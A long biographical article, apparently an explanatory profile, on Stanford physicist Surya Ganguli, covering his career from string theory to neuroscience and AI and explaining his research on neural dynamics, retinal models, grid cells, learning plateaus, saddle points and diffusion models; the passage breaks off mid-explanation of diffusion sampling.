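# Surya Ganguli: his career and work in physics, neuroscience and AI

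## Education, posts and honours

Surya Ganguli is a theoretical physicist at Stanford University who studies how brains and artificial intelligence systems learn and compute. He completed a doctorate in string theory in 2004, spent more than seven years as a postdoctoral researcher in neuroscience, and started his laboratory at Stanford in January 2012. Most of his work since then has been on neural networks, which are large groups of simple connected units whose connection strengths determine what the network computes. In a brain, the units are neurons connected by synapses, while in an artificial network the units and connections are numbers in a computer program.

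An artificial unit multiplies each number it receives by a connection strength, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. Engineers stack these units in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. The adjustable connection strengths are the network's weights, and large language models have billions of them.

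A training program sets the weights automatically. It runs examples through the network and measures the network's error as a single number, the loss. If the network predicts house prices, the loss might be the squared difference between the predicted and real prices. For every weight, the program works out whether a slight increase or decrease would lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with new examples. In symbols, each weight *w* becomes *w* − η ∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the loss and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

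The procedure for training a neural network is easy to describe, but it is much harder to explain why the trained network so often works on examples that were not in its training data. Ganguli usually approaches such questions with statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that derives the behaviour of a large system from the interactions of its many parts. Just as physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, theorists hope to predict what a neural network will learn without tracking individual weights.

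### String theory at Berkeley

Ganguli finished high school at 16. His curriculum vitae, *Surya Ganguli*, which has entries up to 2022, lists four degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), all dated May 1998: bachelor's degrees in physics, mathematics, and electrical engineering and computer science, and a Master of Engineering in electrical engineering and computer science. At the University of California, Berkeley, he earned master's degrees in physics (2000) and mathematics (June 2004) and a PhD in theoretical physics (October 2004). His thesis was *Geometry from Algebra: The Holographic Emergence of Spacetime in String Theory*.

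String theory is an attempt to reconcile gravity with quantum mechanics by treating elementary particles as vibrations of tiny strings. The word "holographic" in the title refers to an idea from the study of black holes. Entropy measures how many ways the microscopic parts of a system can be arranged, and for a gas in a box it grows with the volume of the box. Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking found in the 1970s that the entropy of a black hole grows with its surface area instead. Physicists took this as a hint that a surface around a region of space can hold a complete description of what is inside, much as a flat hologram holds a three-dimensional image.

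Ganguli's doctoral work was about how the geometry of space and time might emerge from the statistical mechanics of large systems without gravity, according to the Simons Foundation's short biography, *Surya Ganguli, Ph.D*. In the cases that physicists understand best, a quantum system on the surface describes the interior, but has no gravity and one dimension fewer. Gravity and the extra dimension emerge only from the collective behaviour of the whole system, as temperature emerges only from many molecules together. So Ganguli was already using statistical mechanics before he began working on neurons.

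In 2003 Ganguli published *Holographic Protection of Chronology in Universes of the Gödel Type* with Edward Boyda, Petr Hořava and Uday Varadarajan, all at Berkeley. The paper, a good example of his work from these years, is about a solution of Einstein's equations that the logician Kurt Gödel presented in 1949. Gödel's universe rotates and permits time travel. Every point in it lies on a closed timelike curve, a path on which a traveller never exceeds the speed of light and always moves forward in local time, yet arrives back at the event where the journey began.

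The argument turns on the odd behaviour of circles in this universe. Take circles of growing radius *r* around an observer, all at one value of the time coordinate. Their circumference is

(2π/Ω) sinh(Ω*r*) √(1 − sinh²(Ω*r*)),

where Ω measures the rotation. Near the observer the circles grow with *r*, as they do in ordinary space. Further out the square root wins. The circumference reaches its maximum where sinh(Ω*r*) = 1/√2, at a radius of about 0.66/Ω, and then shrinks to zero where sinh(Ω*r*) = 1, at about 0.88/Ω. Past that outer radius the quantity under the root is negative, which means that the circle has become a path through time: it is itself a closed timelike curve. Any closed timelike curve that passes through the observer has to go out beyond 0.88/Ω before it can return.

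The physicist Raphael Bousso devised a rule for placing an observer's holographic screen, the surface that carries the description of the interior. The screen goes where light rays traced outward reach a surface whose area stops growing. In Gödel's universe that happens at 0.66/Ω, well within the radius beyond which circles around the observer become closed timelike curves. The region inside the screen therefore contains no complete closed timelike curve. Some of the curves lie wholly outside the screen, and the screen cuts the others into pieces on which cause still precedes effect. Boyda and colleagues concluded that holography can protect the order of time, and they extended the result to the versions of Gödel's universe that occur in string theory.

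The four physicists had some support for their choice of screen. Gödel's universe can be deformed continuously into anti-de Sitter space, the standard setting for holography, and as this happens the screen moves out to infinity and becomes the boundary of that space. But their conclusion depends on accepting a strong form of the holographic principle, in which the screen contains all the information about the observer's world. They called this part of their analysis "phenomenological" and only began to develop the microscopic theory it would need. Astronomers also can't check the result, because Gödel's universe has a negative cosmological constant and the measured one is positive.

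### The change of field

After a paper on time travel in a hypothetical universe, Ganguli turned to theoretical neuroscience. According to the Simons Foundation's biography, he chose the field because its theories could be tested against experiments.

He joined the Sloan-Swartz Center for Theoretical Neurobiology at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in September 2004, a month before the date of his Berkeley doctorate, and stayed until January 2012. He published two string theory papers in 2005, one of them with Hořava, and a 2007 paper with K. Lau and C. Tang on the network that controls cell division in yeast. His first papers on the brain came out in 2008. One of these, on how networks hold traces of past inputs, began a long collaboration with Haim Sompolinsky, a physicist who had helped bring statistical mechanics into the study of neural networks. Together they wrote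 about short-term memory and about compressed sensing, the recovery of a signal from fewer measurements than normally needed.

### Stanford

Ganguli became an assistant professor of applied physics at Stanford in January 2012 and an associate professor with tenure in January 2020. The university's faculty records list him as an associate professor, both in Stanford Medicine's *Surya Ganguli*, a profile that already includes his courses for 2026–27, and in Stanford University's *Surya Ganguli*, an entry on the computer science department's site. Some biographies instead give his title as "professor", including Stanford Law School's *Surya Ganguli*, a speaker's biography from 2025.

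The two faculty records also list the same courtesy appointments (secondary, usually unpaid affiliations with other departments), in neurobiology and electrical engineering. Stanford HAI's older page *Surya Ganguli* and the 2022 curriculum vitae add computer science. The computer science appointment has most likely lapsed, although he still supervises independent study under that department's course numbers.

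His group at Stanford is the Neural Dynamics and Computation Lab. When the lab was new, the Simons Foundation said it studied how networks of neurons and synapses cooperate in perception, the control of movement, and memory. Later descriptions also include artificial networks. His two courses show the same broadening. He teaches *Statistical Mechanics of Learning and Computation* and *A modern explainable AI approach to Theoretical Neuroscience*, which was called *Theoretical Neuroscience* until 2024–25. Stanford Medicine currently lists him as dissertation adviser to six doctoral students and co-adviser to four more. The lab does much of its work with experimental laboratories, whose recordings its theories have to match.

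Ganguli also served for some years as an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which brings together AI researchers from across the university. Stanford's current faculty records list him only as a senior fellow of the institute, so the directorship has probably ended, but HAI has published no end date and biographies still mentioned the role in 2025. In May 2026, HAI announced that it would combine with the university's data science programme under the computer scientist James Landay (*Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute*).

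### Technology companies and investors

From February 2017 to March 2020, Ganguli spent one day a week at Google as a visiting research professor with the deep learning team of Google Brain, then one of the company's AI research groups. In June 2020 he became a research scientist at Facebook AI Research, now part of Meta. His CV gives no end date for the Facebook post, but it was over by October 2023, when Vijay Pande referred to "stints" at both companies.

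The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) announced on 11 October 2023 that Ganguli was joining its health and biology team as a venture partner (Pande, 2023). A venture partner usually advises a firm part-time and does not help run it. According to a16z's *More About Surya*, Ganguli's job was to advise the investing team and the companies it had funded on the theory and application of AI.

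Ganguli has since moved from a16z to a competitor, General Catalyst. Schmidt Sciences' *Surya Ganguli*, a biography for a 2025 fellowship, lists him as a venture partner at General Catalyst and a former venture partner at a16z. The Stanford Law School biography from the same year still lists him at a16z, which suggests that he moved during 2025 or shortly before. General Catalyst invests in young companies and in larger ones that need money to grow, according to Goldman Sachs' *General Catalyst CEO Hemant Taneja on mission-driven investing, health assurance* (2023). Taneja discussed the healthcare, defence and AI sectors in an interview reported by Luna (2024). Ganguli therefore speaks about AI as an academic who also works with people who invest in it.

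### The Simons Collaboration

Since 2025 Ganguli has directed the Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation, a research programme involving universities in North America, Europe and Asia. The Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy for mathematics and basic science, gives its collaborations up to $2 million a year for four years and may extend them for three more. The first four years are therefore capped at $8 million, or about half a million dollars for each of the 17 investigators, including overheads. This pays for students, postdocs and meetings, but would not cover training a leading AI model, which the programme does not need to do.

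It aims to find out why AI works by treating it as a complex physical system. The members want to know how the structure of the data (the regularities in a network's inputs), the dynamics of learning (the path the weights follow during training) and the architecture (how the units connect) combine to produce abilities such as reasoning. Ganguli (2026) argued for a similar union of physics, neuroscience and AI in *Toward a Science of Intelligence*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus*.

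The 16 other investigators are:

| Institution | Investigators |
|---|---|
| University of Maryland, College Park | Yasaman Bahri, Maissam Barkeshli |
| Harvard University | Michael Douglas, Cengiz Pehlevan |
| New York University | Julia Kempe, Yann LeCun |
| Johns Hopkins University | Brice Ménard, Matthieu Wyart |
| École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne | Florent Krzakala, Lenka Zdeborová |
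| Stanford University | Eva Silverstein |
| Northeastern University | James Halverson |
| Syracuse University | Alexander Maloney |
| University of Montreal | Irina Rish |
| Leipzig University | Bernd Rosenow |
| Academia Sinica, Taiwan | Miranda Cheng |

LeCun is one of the founders of modern deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. Douglas and Silverstein, like Ganguli, started in string theory. Bahri was first author on a 2020 review, *Statistical mechanics of deep learning*, with Ganguli and four others.

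### Honours

The years below show when each award began. The numbers of recipients come from Ganguli's curriculum vitae, except the 2022 number, which is how many outstanding main-track papers NeurIPS announced that year.

| Year | Honour | Recipients |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Swartz Fellowship in computational neuroscience | |
| 2009 | Burroughs Wellcome Career Award at the Scientific Interface | 6 postdoctoral fellows in the US |
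| 2012 | Terman Award, Stanford University | |
| 2013 | Sloan Research Fellowship | 20 neuroscientists in the US |
| 2013 | Outstanding Paper Award, NeurIPS | 3 papers out of 1,420 |
| 2014 | James S. McDonnell Foundation Scholar Award in human cognition | 8 scientists worldwide |
| 2015 | McKnight Scholar Award | 6 neuroscientists in the US |
| 2016 | Simons Investigator, mathematical modelling of living systems | 4 scientists in the US |
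| 2019 | CAREER award, National Science Foundation | |
| 2021 | Best Paper honourable mention, International Conference on Machine Learning | |
| 2022 | Outstanding Paper Award, NeurIPS | 13 papers |
| 2023 | Schmidt Science Polymath Award | |
| 2025 | Schmidt AI2050 Senior Fellowship | |

Most of these awards fund future work rather than reward past work. The Burroughs Wellcome award is for people trained in physics, mathematics or computing who take up biological questions, which was Ganguli's situation in 2009. The Sloan, McKnight and CAREER awards support scientists in their first years as professors. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gives its Polymath awards to recently tenured professors who want to work across disciplines. Ganguli planned to study how a computation arises from many simple elements, whether neurons, artificial units, or atoms and photons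 that behave like a neural circuit, according to *Surya Ganguli*, Schmidt Sciences' notice of the 2023 award. The 2025 fellowship is for AI alone and supports mathematical theories of how generative models and language models create and reason.

Ganguli won the first of his two NeurIPS awards in 2013. Stanford's profile dates it to 2014, and his curriculum vitae gives 2013 in one place and 2014 in another. NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018, is one of the main conferences in machine learning. Its organisers' *NIPS 2013 Awards* (2013) lists *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, by Subhaneil Lahiri and Ganguli, as one of three winners. He did not win in 2014, when NIPS honoured only two papers, as Thomas reported in *New Research Brings Precision to Sampling Methods Used in Statistics* for Microsoft, whose researchers had co-written one of them. Rutgers announced the other, by Anshumali Shrivastava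 and Ping Li.

Theorists often represent a synapse by one number, its strength, although a real synapse contains complex molecular machinery. In their 2013 paper, *A memory frontier for complex synapses*, Lahiri and Ganguli instead treated a synapse as a system with many internal states and asked what this added complexity contributes to learning and memory.

*Beyond neural scaling laws*, by Ben Sorscher, Robert Geirhos, Shashank Shekhar, Ganguli and Ari Morcos, was one of 13 main-track papers named outstanding at NeurIPS 2022 (Agarwal, Oh and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Awards*). The paper examines how discarding less useful training data can make learning more efficient.

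## Research tested against recordings from brains

### Attention and decisions in monkeys

Ganguli had left string theory for neuroscience, where experiments could contradict his theories. In one of his first papers on the brain, he tried to explain an odd coincidence in recordings from monkeys. James Bisley and Michael Goldberg had measured neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the cortex that helps direct attention and eye movements. Each monkey remembered the position of a target while a distractor flashed somewhere else. Tests of how well the monkey saw faint patterns at the two places showed that its attention jumped to the distractor and returned to the target a few hundred milliseconds later. The activity of single neurons predicted when attention would return. A neuron's response to the distractor was strong at first and then weakened, and attention returned at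 about the time this response fell below the neuron's steady response to the target.

LIP neurons differ widely in how fast they fire, so it was strange that they should agree on the time. Ganguli worked on the problem with the theorist Kenneth Miller and with the experimenters whose data they used: Bisley, Goldberg, Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen. Their answer is in the title of the 2008 paper, *One-Dimensional Dynamics of Attention and Decision Making in LIP*. The firing rates of 100 neurons define a point in a space of 100 dimensions, and in principle the point could wander anywhere in it. The paper proposed that the connections within LIP make every pattern of activity but one die away quickly. The surviving pattern can only grow or shrink as a whole, so the firing rate of neuron *i* is

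*r*ᵢ(*t*) = *a*(*t*) *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the neuron's fixed share of the pattern and *a*(*t*) is the pattern's overall strength. If the strength is *d*(*t*) for the distractor and *m*(*t*) for the target, the two responses cross when *d*(*t*) = *m*(*t*). The neuron's own share cancels out, and all the neurons give the same time.

The model also predicted that a neuron that fires twice as fast as its neighbour when the monkey is doing nothing should fire about twice as fast during the slow parts of a task. Recordings matched this prediction both in the attention experiment and in an experiment by Roitman and Shadlen in which monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. Because the two tasks were so different, the match is less likely to be a coincidence.

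But the experimenters had recorded the neurons one at a time and averaged over many trials, which hides what the population does during a single decision. Miller has since returned to the question with recordings of many LIP neurons at once. In *The geometry of the neural state space of decisions*, Monsalve-Mercado and Miller found that activity during single decisions moves within two dimensions, and that fast and slow decisions follow different paths. One dimension now looks like a good approximation for averaged activity but not a full account of LIP.

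### How long a network can hold a memory

A single fading pattern can store one quantity, but remembering a phone number requires storing a sequence. Isolated neurons lose their inputs within milliseconds, while people remember a sequence for seconds, so the connections between neurons must make the memory last longer. Ganguli, Huh and Sompolinsky (2008) worked out how much longer these connections can make it last. Their study was purely theoretical and included no recordings.

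In their model, the activity *x* of *N* neurons at each time step is

*x*(*n*) = *W x*(*n* − 1) + *v s*(*n*) + noise,

where *s* is the incoming signal, *v* describes how it enters the network and *W* holds the connection strengths. They measured memory with Fisher information, which here means how precisely an observer could work out an input from *k* steps ago by looking only at the network's present activity. Adding this up over all past inputs gives the total memory.

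For a large class of networks, the total is 1/ε, where ε is the noise power, regardless of the number of neurons. The class includes every network in which the two neurons in each pair influence each other equally. A network in this class can spread its memory over a longer time, but it then retains less about each moment. Feedback strengthens the noise along with the signal.

A chain, in which each neuron passes the signal to the next, can do better. If each neuron passes on exactly what it receives, a signal that has travelled *k* steps has picked up noise *k* + 1 times, so its signal-to-noise ratio is 1/((*k* + 1)ε). Summing these ratios over the chain gives a total memory that grows only as the logarithm of *N*. If each neuron instead multiplies its input by a gain *g* greater than 1, the signal outgrows the noise that enters later. The ratio then settles at (1 − 1/*g*²)/ε, which makes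 the total memory proportional to *N*.

Real neurons cannot amplify a signal without limit, because their firing rates have a ceiling. Ganguli and colleagues showed that this limits memory to roughly the square root of the number of neurons. A chain whose layers get wider can reach the limit because it spreads the growing signal over more cells. In his slides for a later talk, *Fisher information, compressed sensing, and the origins of sequence memory*, Ganguli gave an example with 135 layers and about 9,000 neurons. At 10 milliseconds per layer, it holds a sequence for 1.35 seconds. Doubling that time would take about four times as many neurons.

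The theory narrows down the kinds of wiring that could support this sort of memory, but it does not show that any brain area works this way. The feedforward chain may be hidden inside a network that looks recurrent. The limits also depend on the signal. Ganguli and Sompolinsky found that a network can remember more time steps than it has neurons when noise is negligible and the input is mostly silence.

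### A digital twin of the retina

At Stanford, Ganguli began to fit artificial networks directly to recordings of brain circuits. He calls some of these models digital twins. A digital twin predicts how the recorded circuit responds, including in situations that were not in the recordings. Researchers can run experiments on the twin far faster than on an animal. Ganguli hopes to build twins of much larger brain systems, partly to study consciousness.

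In the retina, light enters at one end of the circuit, and ganglion cells at the other end send the result to the brain. More than 50 types of interneuron lie between them. Most of what physiologists know about this circuit comes from artificial stimuli such as flashing spots and moving bars. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) asked whether one model could predict the retina's responses to natural images, and whether the model's internal parts would resemble real cells. Ganguli's group worked on the project with the laboratory of Stephen Baccus, a Stanford neurobiologist.

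The experimenters placed retinas from larval tiger salamanders on an array of 60 electrodes and showed them photographs. The image changed every second and jittered in between, as it does on the retina of an animal whose eyes are never quite still. The model had three layers. Each of the first two contained eight types of unit, repeated across the image, and the third had one unit for each recorded ganglion cell. Training lowered the loss

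*L* = (1/*T*) Σ (*ŷ*ₜ − *y*ₜ log *ŷ*ₜ),

where *y*ₜ is the recorded firing rate in a 10-millisecond interval, *ŷ*ₜ is the model's prediction and *T* is the number of intervals. For each interval the loss is lowest when the two rates are equal.

Trained on about 54 minutes of data, the model predicted responses to new scenes much better than the standard simpler models did, and almost as well as one set of a cell's responses predicted another. That last benchmark was not very demanding, because each test scene was repeated only five to ten times, and more repeats would raise it. The results come from 26 cells in three retinas. Seventeen of the cells were of one fast type, and only one was a pure ON cell, which responds to brightening.

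Maheswaranathan and colleagues then gave the model the artificial stimuli used in earlier experiments, which were not in its training data. It reproduced all seven effects in the table. They also trained the same kind of network on responses to white noise, a flickering pattern of random black and white squares. That version did worse on most of the effects.

| Effect | What ganglion cells do | Model trained on white noise |
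|---|---|---|
| Contrast adaptation | Respond faster and less sensitively when flicker is strong | Faster, but without the correct loss of sensitivity |
| Latency coding | Respond sooner to stronger flashes | Much weaker |
| Frequency doubling | Respond twice per cycle to a reversing pattern | Similar |
| Polarity reversal | Switch between preferring dark and light | Weaker |
| Motion reversal | Fire together when a moving bar turns back | Weaker |
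| Motion anticipation | Shift their activity ahead of a moving bar | Slightly weaker |
| Omitted stimulus response | Fire a burst when a regular series of flashes skips one | Absent |

The two versions had the same structure and the same amount of data, so the difference must come from what the retina was looking at. The models at first lacked an eighth effect, sensitivity to an object moving against its background. The photographs contained no such motion, but the effect appeared when the researchers trained new models on responses to films of swimming fish.

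Ganguli slightly overstated the twin's abilities when he wrote that it can "reproduce two decades of experiments on the retina". The model uses only the previous 400 milliseconds of input, so it cannot capture slower kinds of adaptation that physiologists have also studied.

The team compared the inner units with recordings of 43 interneurons from other retinas. For each interneuron, they searched the 16 types of inner unit, at every position, for the unit whose activity most closely matched the cell's. Picking the best of so many candidates favours a good match, but the best matches were about as close as those between one real interneuron and another, which is a fair standard, and the model had never been fitted to an interneuron. Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not claim that each layer of the model corresponds to one class of cell.

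They could also work out which inner units caused a response. Hidenori Tanaka multiplied each unit's activity by the output's average sensitivity to that unit as the stimulus went from plain grey to full strength. The contributions of the eight types in the first layer add up exactly to the predicted firing rate. For the skipped flash, the analysis pointed to two types of unit that respond to darkening and one that responds to brightening. A much smaller model with only these three types still produced the burst. This gives a specific hypothesis about the retina, which will need to be tested in experiments on the real cells. Ganguli helped design the study and its experiments and write the paper. Team members including Niru Maheswaranathan and Lane McIntosh did the recordings and most of the modelling.

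### The dispute over grid cells

The retina model was trained on neural recordings, but the networks Ganguli studied in his work on grid cells were trained only on a task, which makes it harder to say what they reveal about the brain. A grid cell is a neuron that fires when an animal is at any point on a hexagonal lattice of locations. Edvard and May-Britt Moser's group described these cells in the rat's entorhinal cortex in 2005. In 2018, two teams reported that artificial networks developed grid-like patterns when trained to do path integration, which is keeping track of position from speed and direction alone.

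Ben Sorscher, Gabriel Mel, Samuel Ocko and Ganguli explained why in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). They developed the theory further in a 2023 paper with Lisa Giocomo, whose Stanford laboratory records from grid cells. Ganguli was the paper's senior author. Their networks output the activity of simulated place cells, each most active around one location. They gave each place cell a centre of excitation surrounded by a ring of inhibition.

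The network builds these outputs by combining patterns from its inner units. Because the place cells cover space evenly, the most useful patterns are waves, and the best waves are those that contribute most to the place cells' own shape. For a centre with an inhibitory ring, waves of one length contribute much more than others, whichever direction they point.

If the units cannot have negative firing rates, as real neurons cannot, the tie breaks. The constraint adds a term to the mathematics that rewards sets of three waves whose wave vectors (arrows that give each wave's direction and spacing) satisfy

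**k**₁ + **k**₂ + **k**₃ = 0.

Three arrows of equal length add up to zero only if they point 120 degrees apart. Three waves in those directions, added together, make a hexagonal lattice.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and the MIT neuroscientist Ila Fiete objected in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Nearly 90% learned to track position, but only about 10% of those had any grid-like units. The patterns disappeared when the place cells had a bump of activity with no inhibitory ring, or when the network reported its coordinates instead. Schaeffer and his co-authors concluded that the researchers' choices had produced the hexagons, not the need to track position.

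Sorscher, Mel, Giocomo, Ganguli and two colleagues replied the same year that their theory predicted these failures. A plain bump does not pick out a wavelength as a bump with a ring does, so no grid should form. On this view, the success rate was low mostly because the critics tried many unsuitable settings. Schaeffer, Fiete and others answered in 2023 that the reply had confirmed their point, and that the theory was only a rough guide to what trained networks do.

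The two sides agree that path integration alone does not guarantee grid cells, but they disagree about what follows from this. The theory of Sorscher and his colleagues convincingly explains why some artificial networks form hexagons. It is weaker as an explanation of why animals have grid cells, because it needs a training signal from place cells of a particular shape, and it is unclear whether the brain provides one. The width chosen for the simulated place cells also sets the spacing of the grid, whereas real animals have several groups of grid cells with different spacings. Comparisons with recordings have not settled the matter. A 2021 study led by Aran Nayebi and co-written by Ganguli found that networks of this kind predicted the activity of neurons in the mouse entorhinal cortex well, but critics argue that such a fit can be good even when the explanation is wrong.

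### Changing the activity of a brain

A model can fit recordings for the wrong reasons, so a stronger test is to change the neurons' activity and observe the effect. Karl Deisseroth's laboratory at Stanford does this with optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons a gene that makes them respond to light. James Marshel, Yoon Seok Kim, Timothy Machado and colleagues used a new light-sensitive protein and holographic beams to switch on chosen neurons in the visual cortex of mice. *Science* published their paper, *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*, in 2019. Ganguli, a co-author, worked on the theory with Jonathan Kadmon, a postdoc in his group.

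The mice had learned to respond differently to horizontal and vertical stripes. The experimenters found neurons that responded most to one orientation and stimulated them without showing any stripes. The mice responded as if they had seen that orientation. Ganguli later noted that about twenty well-chosen neurons were enough. Once the number of stimulated neurons passed a threshold, activity spread to many other neurons tuned to the same orientation, and the pattern resembled the one that real stripes produce.

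The animals' choice depended on which neurons the light reached, so the experiment shows that these cells can cause the behaviour. That the mice had a visual experience is an inference from their behaviour. Deisseroth pointed out a puzzle at the time. If twenty neurons can set off a percept, random activity ought to make animals hallucinate constantly.

Ganguli's more recent work with the Stanford neuroscientist John Huguenard uses a model to decide how to stimulate the brain. They study absence seizures, brief lapses of consciousness during which large, rhythmic waves spread across the cortex. Jacob Hull led the research. In 2023, Hull, Ganguli and Huguenard presented an early stage of it in *Machine Learning Based System Discovery Identifies Cortical Inter-regional Coupling and Synchrony*, which described synchrony between cortical regions as a mechanism of the seizures. They released a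 fuller account in 2025 as a preprint, *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism*.

They recorded from 16 sites on the brains of mice with a mutation in the gene *Scn8a* that causes such seizures. They used an algorithm called SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) instead of training a network with thousands of weights. SINDy starts with a long list of terms that might govern how the signals change, such as *x*, *x*² or the product of signals from two regions. It then keeps only the few terms that account for most of the change, which gives a short set of equations that a person can read.

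The equations describe a group of oscillators that influence one another according to their size and timing. When the somatosensory and motor regions lock into a particular rhythm, the waves grow into a seizure. Hull, Ganguli and Huguenard (2025) reported in *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies a Multi-regional Absence Seizure Mechanism* that simulations matched 60 measurements of the real seizures at once. Recordings from probes with 1,152 sites then showed that the cells involved were in layer 5 of the two cortical regions and in the posterior thalamic nucleus (PO), a structure deep in the brain that exchanges signals with both.

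The team used the model to determine where and when to stimulate. Ganguli describes the final step as deriving signals that controlled seizure size in the twin, then using them to control seizures in the actual brain. In the mice, light pulses to the two cortical regions worked together to start a seizure, depending on their relative timing. In a revised version of *Interpretable Machine Learning Identifies an Emergent Absence Seizure Mechanism*, Hull, Denomme and colleagues (2026) added that PO controls how strongly the cortical regions affect each other.

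These interventions are good evidence that the circuit helps cause seizures in this strain of mice. Absence epilepsy has many genetic causes, so researchers will need to check whether the same equations hold in other animals and people. A treatment would also have to use the timing to weaken seizures rather than start them. Ganguli and Huguenard share the federal grant that supports the work.

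## Research on how artificial networks learn

In the brain experiments, Ganguli's collaborators could record only a small share of an animal's neurons, and they rarely knew how strongly one neuron was connected to another. In an artificial network, researchers can read every weight and record every unit. The note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* adds that the recordings contain no noise and that researchers can return to exactly the same units for more data. Researchers can also retrain a network from the same starting weights and change only one thing, such as the data.

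Knowing every number in a network doesn't explain how it learns, so Ganguli and his collaborators usually start with a case simple enough to solve mathematically, then train more realistic networks to see whether the result holds.

### Plateaus and saddle points

During training, a deep network's loss often barely changes for a long time and then drops suddenly. Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Ganguli explained this behaviour for linear networks, whose units only sum their weighted inputs, in their 2013 paper *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*. Saxe was then in Stanford's electrical engineering department, and McClelland is a psychologist there.

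Suppose a network receives the name of a living thing and has to output its properties, such as wings or roots. The training data contain patterns of different strengths. A strong pattern separates animals from plants, because many properties depend on that difference, and a weaker one separates birds from fish. Each pattern passes through two layers of weights. If *a* and *b* are the sizes of the weights that carry a pattern in the first and second layers, the network reproduces the pattern with strength *u* = *ab*. Training moves *u* towards the pattern's true strength, *s*. When *a* and *b* are equal, the rate of change is

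d*u*/d*t* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*)/τ,

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The factor *u* causes the plateau. The correction to each weight is proportional to the size of the other weight, so learning is very slow while both are small. Solving the equation gives the time it takes to get from a strength of *u*₀ to *u*_f:

*t* = (τ/2*s*) ln[*u*_f(*s* − *u*₀) / (*u*₀(*s* − *u*_f))].

A network that starts at *u*₀ = 0.001 takes about 4.9τ to learn a pattern with *s* = 1 to 95% of its true strength. A pattern with *s* = 2 takes about 2.6τ, a little over half as long. The weaker pattern needs about 2τ to reach 5% of its strength. Smaller starting weights would lengthen this plateau, but the climb from 5% to 95% would still take about 2.9τ.

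The formula is exact only if the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights keep the patterns from interfering with one another. In simulations, linear networks with small random starting weights followed nearly the same curves. So did nonlinear networks on the same task, although Saxe and colleagues warned that the nonlinear result probably depends on the task.

Linear networks lack most of what makes deep networks useful. A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so it can't learn even a simple rule such as "one or the other, but not both". The solution describes how fast a network learns, but it can't explain how a deep network performs tasks such as recognising a face.

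In 2019 the same three researchers built on the 2013 result, using linear networks to model how children's concepts develop from broad categories to narrow ones. The review *Neural networks* (2023) describes this work. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) extended the approach to networks whose units output zero when their summed input is negative.

The plateau at the start of training is an example of a saddle point, a place where the loss is flat but still falls in some directions. When *a* and *b* are both zero, changing either weight alone has no effect, but the loss falls if the two grow together. Ganguli and five researchers at the University of Montreal, including Yoshua Bengio, argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) that saddle points are the main obstacle to training large networks.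 Many people had instead blamed local minima, where the loss is still high but every small change to the weights raises it.

A coin-flip argument gives the intuition. At a flat place, the loss curves either up or down in each direction. If each direction were an independent coin flip, the chance that all *N* curve up would be 1/2ᴺ, which is about one in a thousand for ten directions and less than one in 10³⁰ for a hundred. Large networks have billions of directions, one for each weight, so a flat place would almost always have at least one direction in which the loss curves down.

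The coin flips are only a heuristic, because the curvatures at a point are not independent and the odds change with the loss. Dauphin and colleagues relied on a calculation by the physicists Alan Bray and David Dean for random functions of many variables. At a flat point, the curvatures form a semicircular distribution that shifts with the function's value. Many are negative when the value is high, and all are positive when it is near its lowest. Almost all minima are therefore nearly as good as the best one.

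The loss of a neural network is not a random function, so the team also trained small networks on pictures of digits and objects, shrunk to 10 × 10 pixels, and searched for flat points in the loss. Points with a higher loss had a larger share of downward directions, as the theory predicted. However, the distribution of curvatures was not a semicircle, and many curvatures were close to zero, which suggests that plateaus surround the flat points.

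The team also proposed a way to escape saddle points. The classical Newton method divides the step in each direction by the curvature, which speeds up progress across flat regions. But where the curvature is negative, this reverses the step and moves the weights towards the saddle point. Dauphin and colleagues instead divided by the absolute value of the curvature. In a test on a network with seven hidden layers, ordinary training stalled at an error of 1.0. Their method then reduced the error to 0.57, compared with a previous best of 0.69.

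Most engineers still use variants of gradient descent, partly because calculating curvature for large networks takes a lot of computation. The measurements of flat points also seem less reliable than they did in 2014. Frye, Simon and colleagues found in *Critical Point-Finding Methods Reveal Gradient-Flat Regions of Deep Network Losses* (2020) that the methods used to locate these points often stop where the slope is not zero. Ganguli still uses the argument, but says only that it "may play a key role" in explaining why training succeeds.

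### Diffusion models

Many of today's image generators are diffusion models, which learn to reverse the gradual addition of noise to data. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Eric Weiss, Niru Maheswaranathan and Ganguli introduced the method in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). Weiss was at Berkeley and the others were at Stanford. They wanted a model that could fit complicated data but was still easy to calculate with, and they built one using ideas from the physics of systems that change over time.

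The method starts by destroying the training data. A program takes an image *x*₀ and repeatedly shrinks its pixel values slightly and adds a little noise:

*x*ₜ = √(1 − βₜ) *x*ₜ₋₁ + √βₜ ε,

where ε is fresh random noise and βₜ is a small number that sets how much of it enters at step *t*. After enough steps, practically nothing of the image remains.

Turning noise into an image in a single step would be extremely hard, but undoing one small step is much easier. Mathematicians had known since the 1940s that if each step is small enough, its reverse has the same form, a slight shift plus random noise, so the network only has to learn the average and spread of each reverse step. Training adjusts the weights to make the original data as probable as possible under the model (strictly, it raises a lower limit on that probability). To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and applies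 the learned reverse steps one after another.

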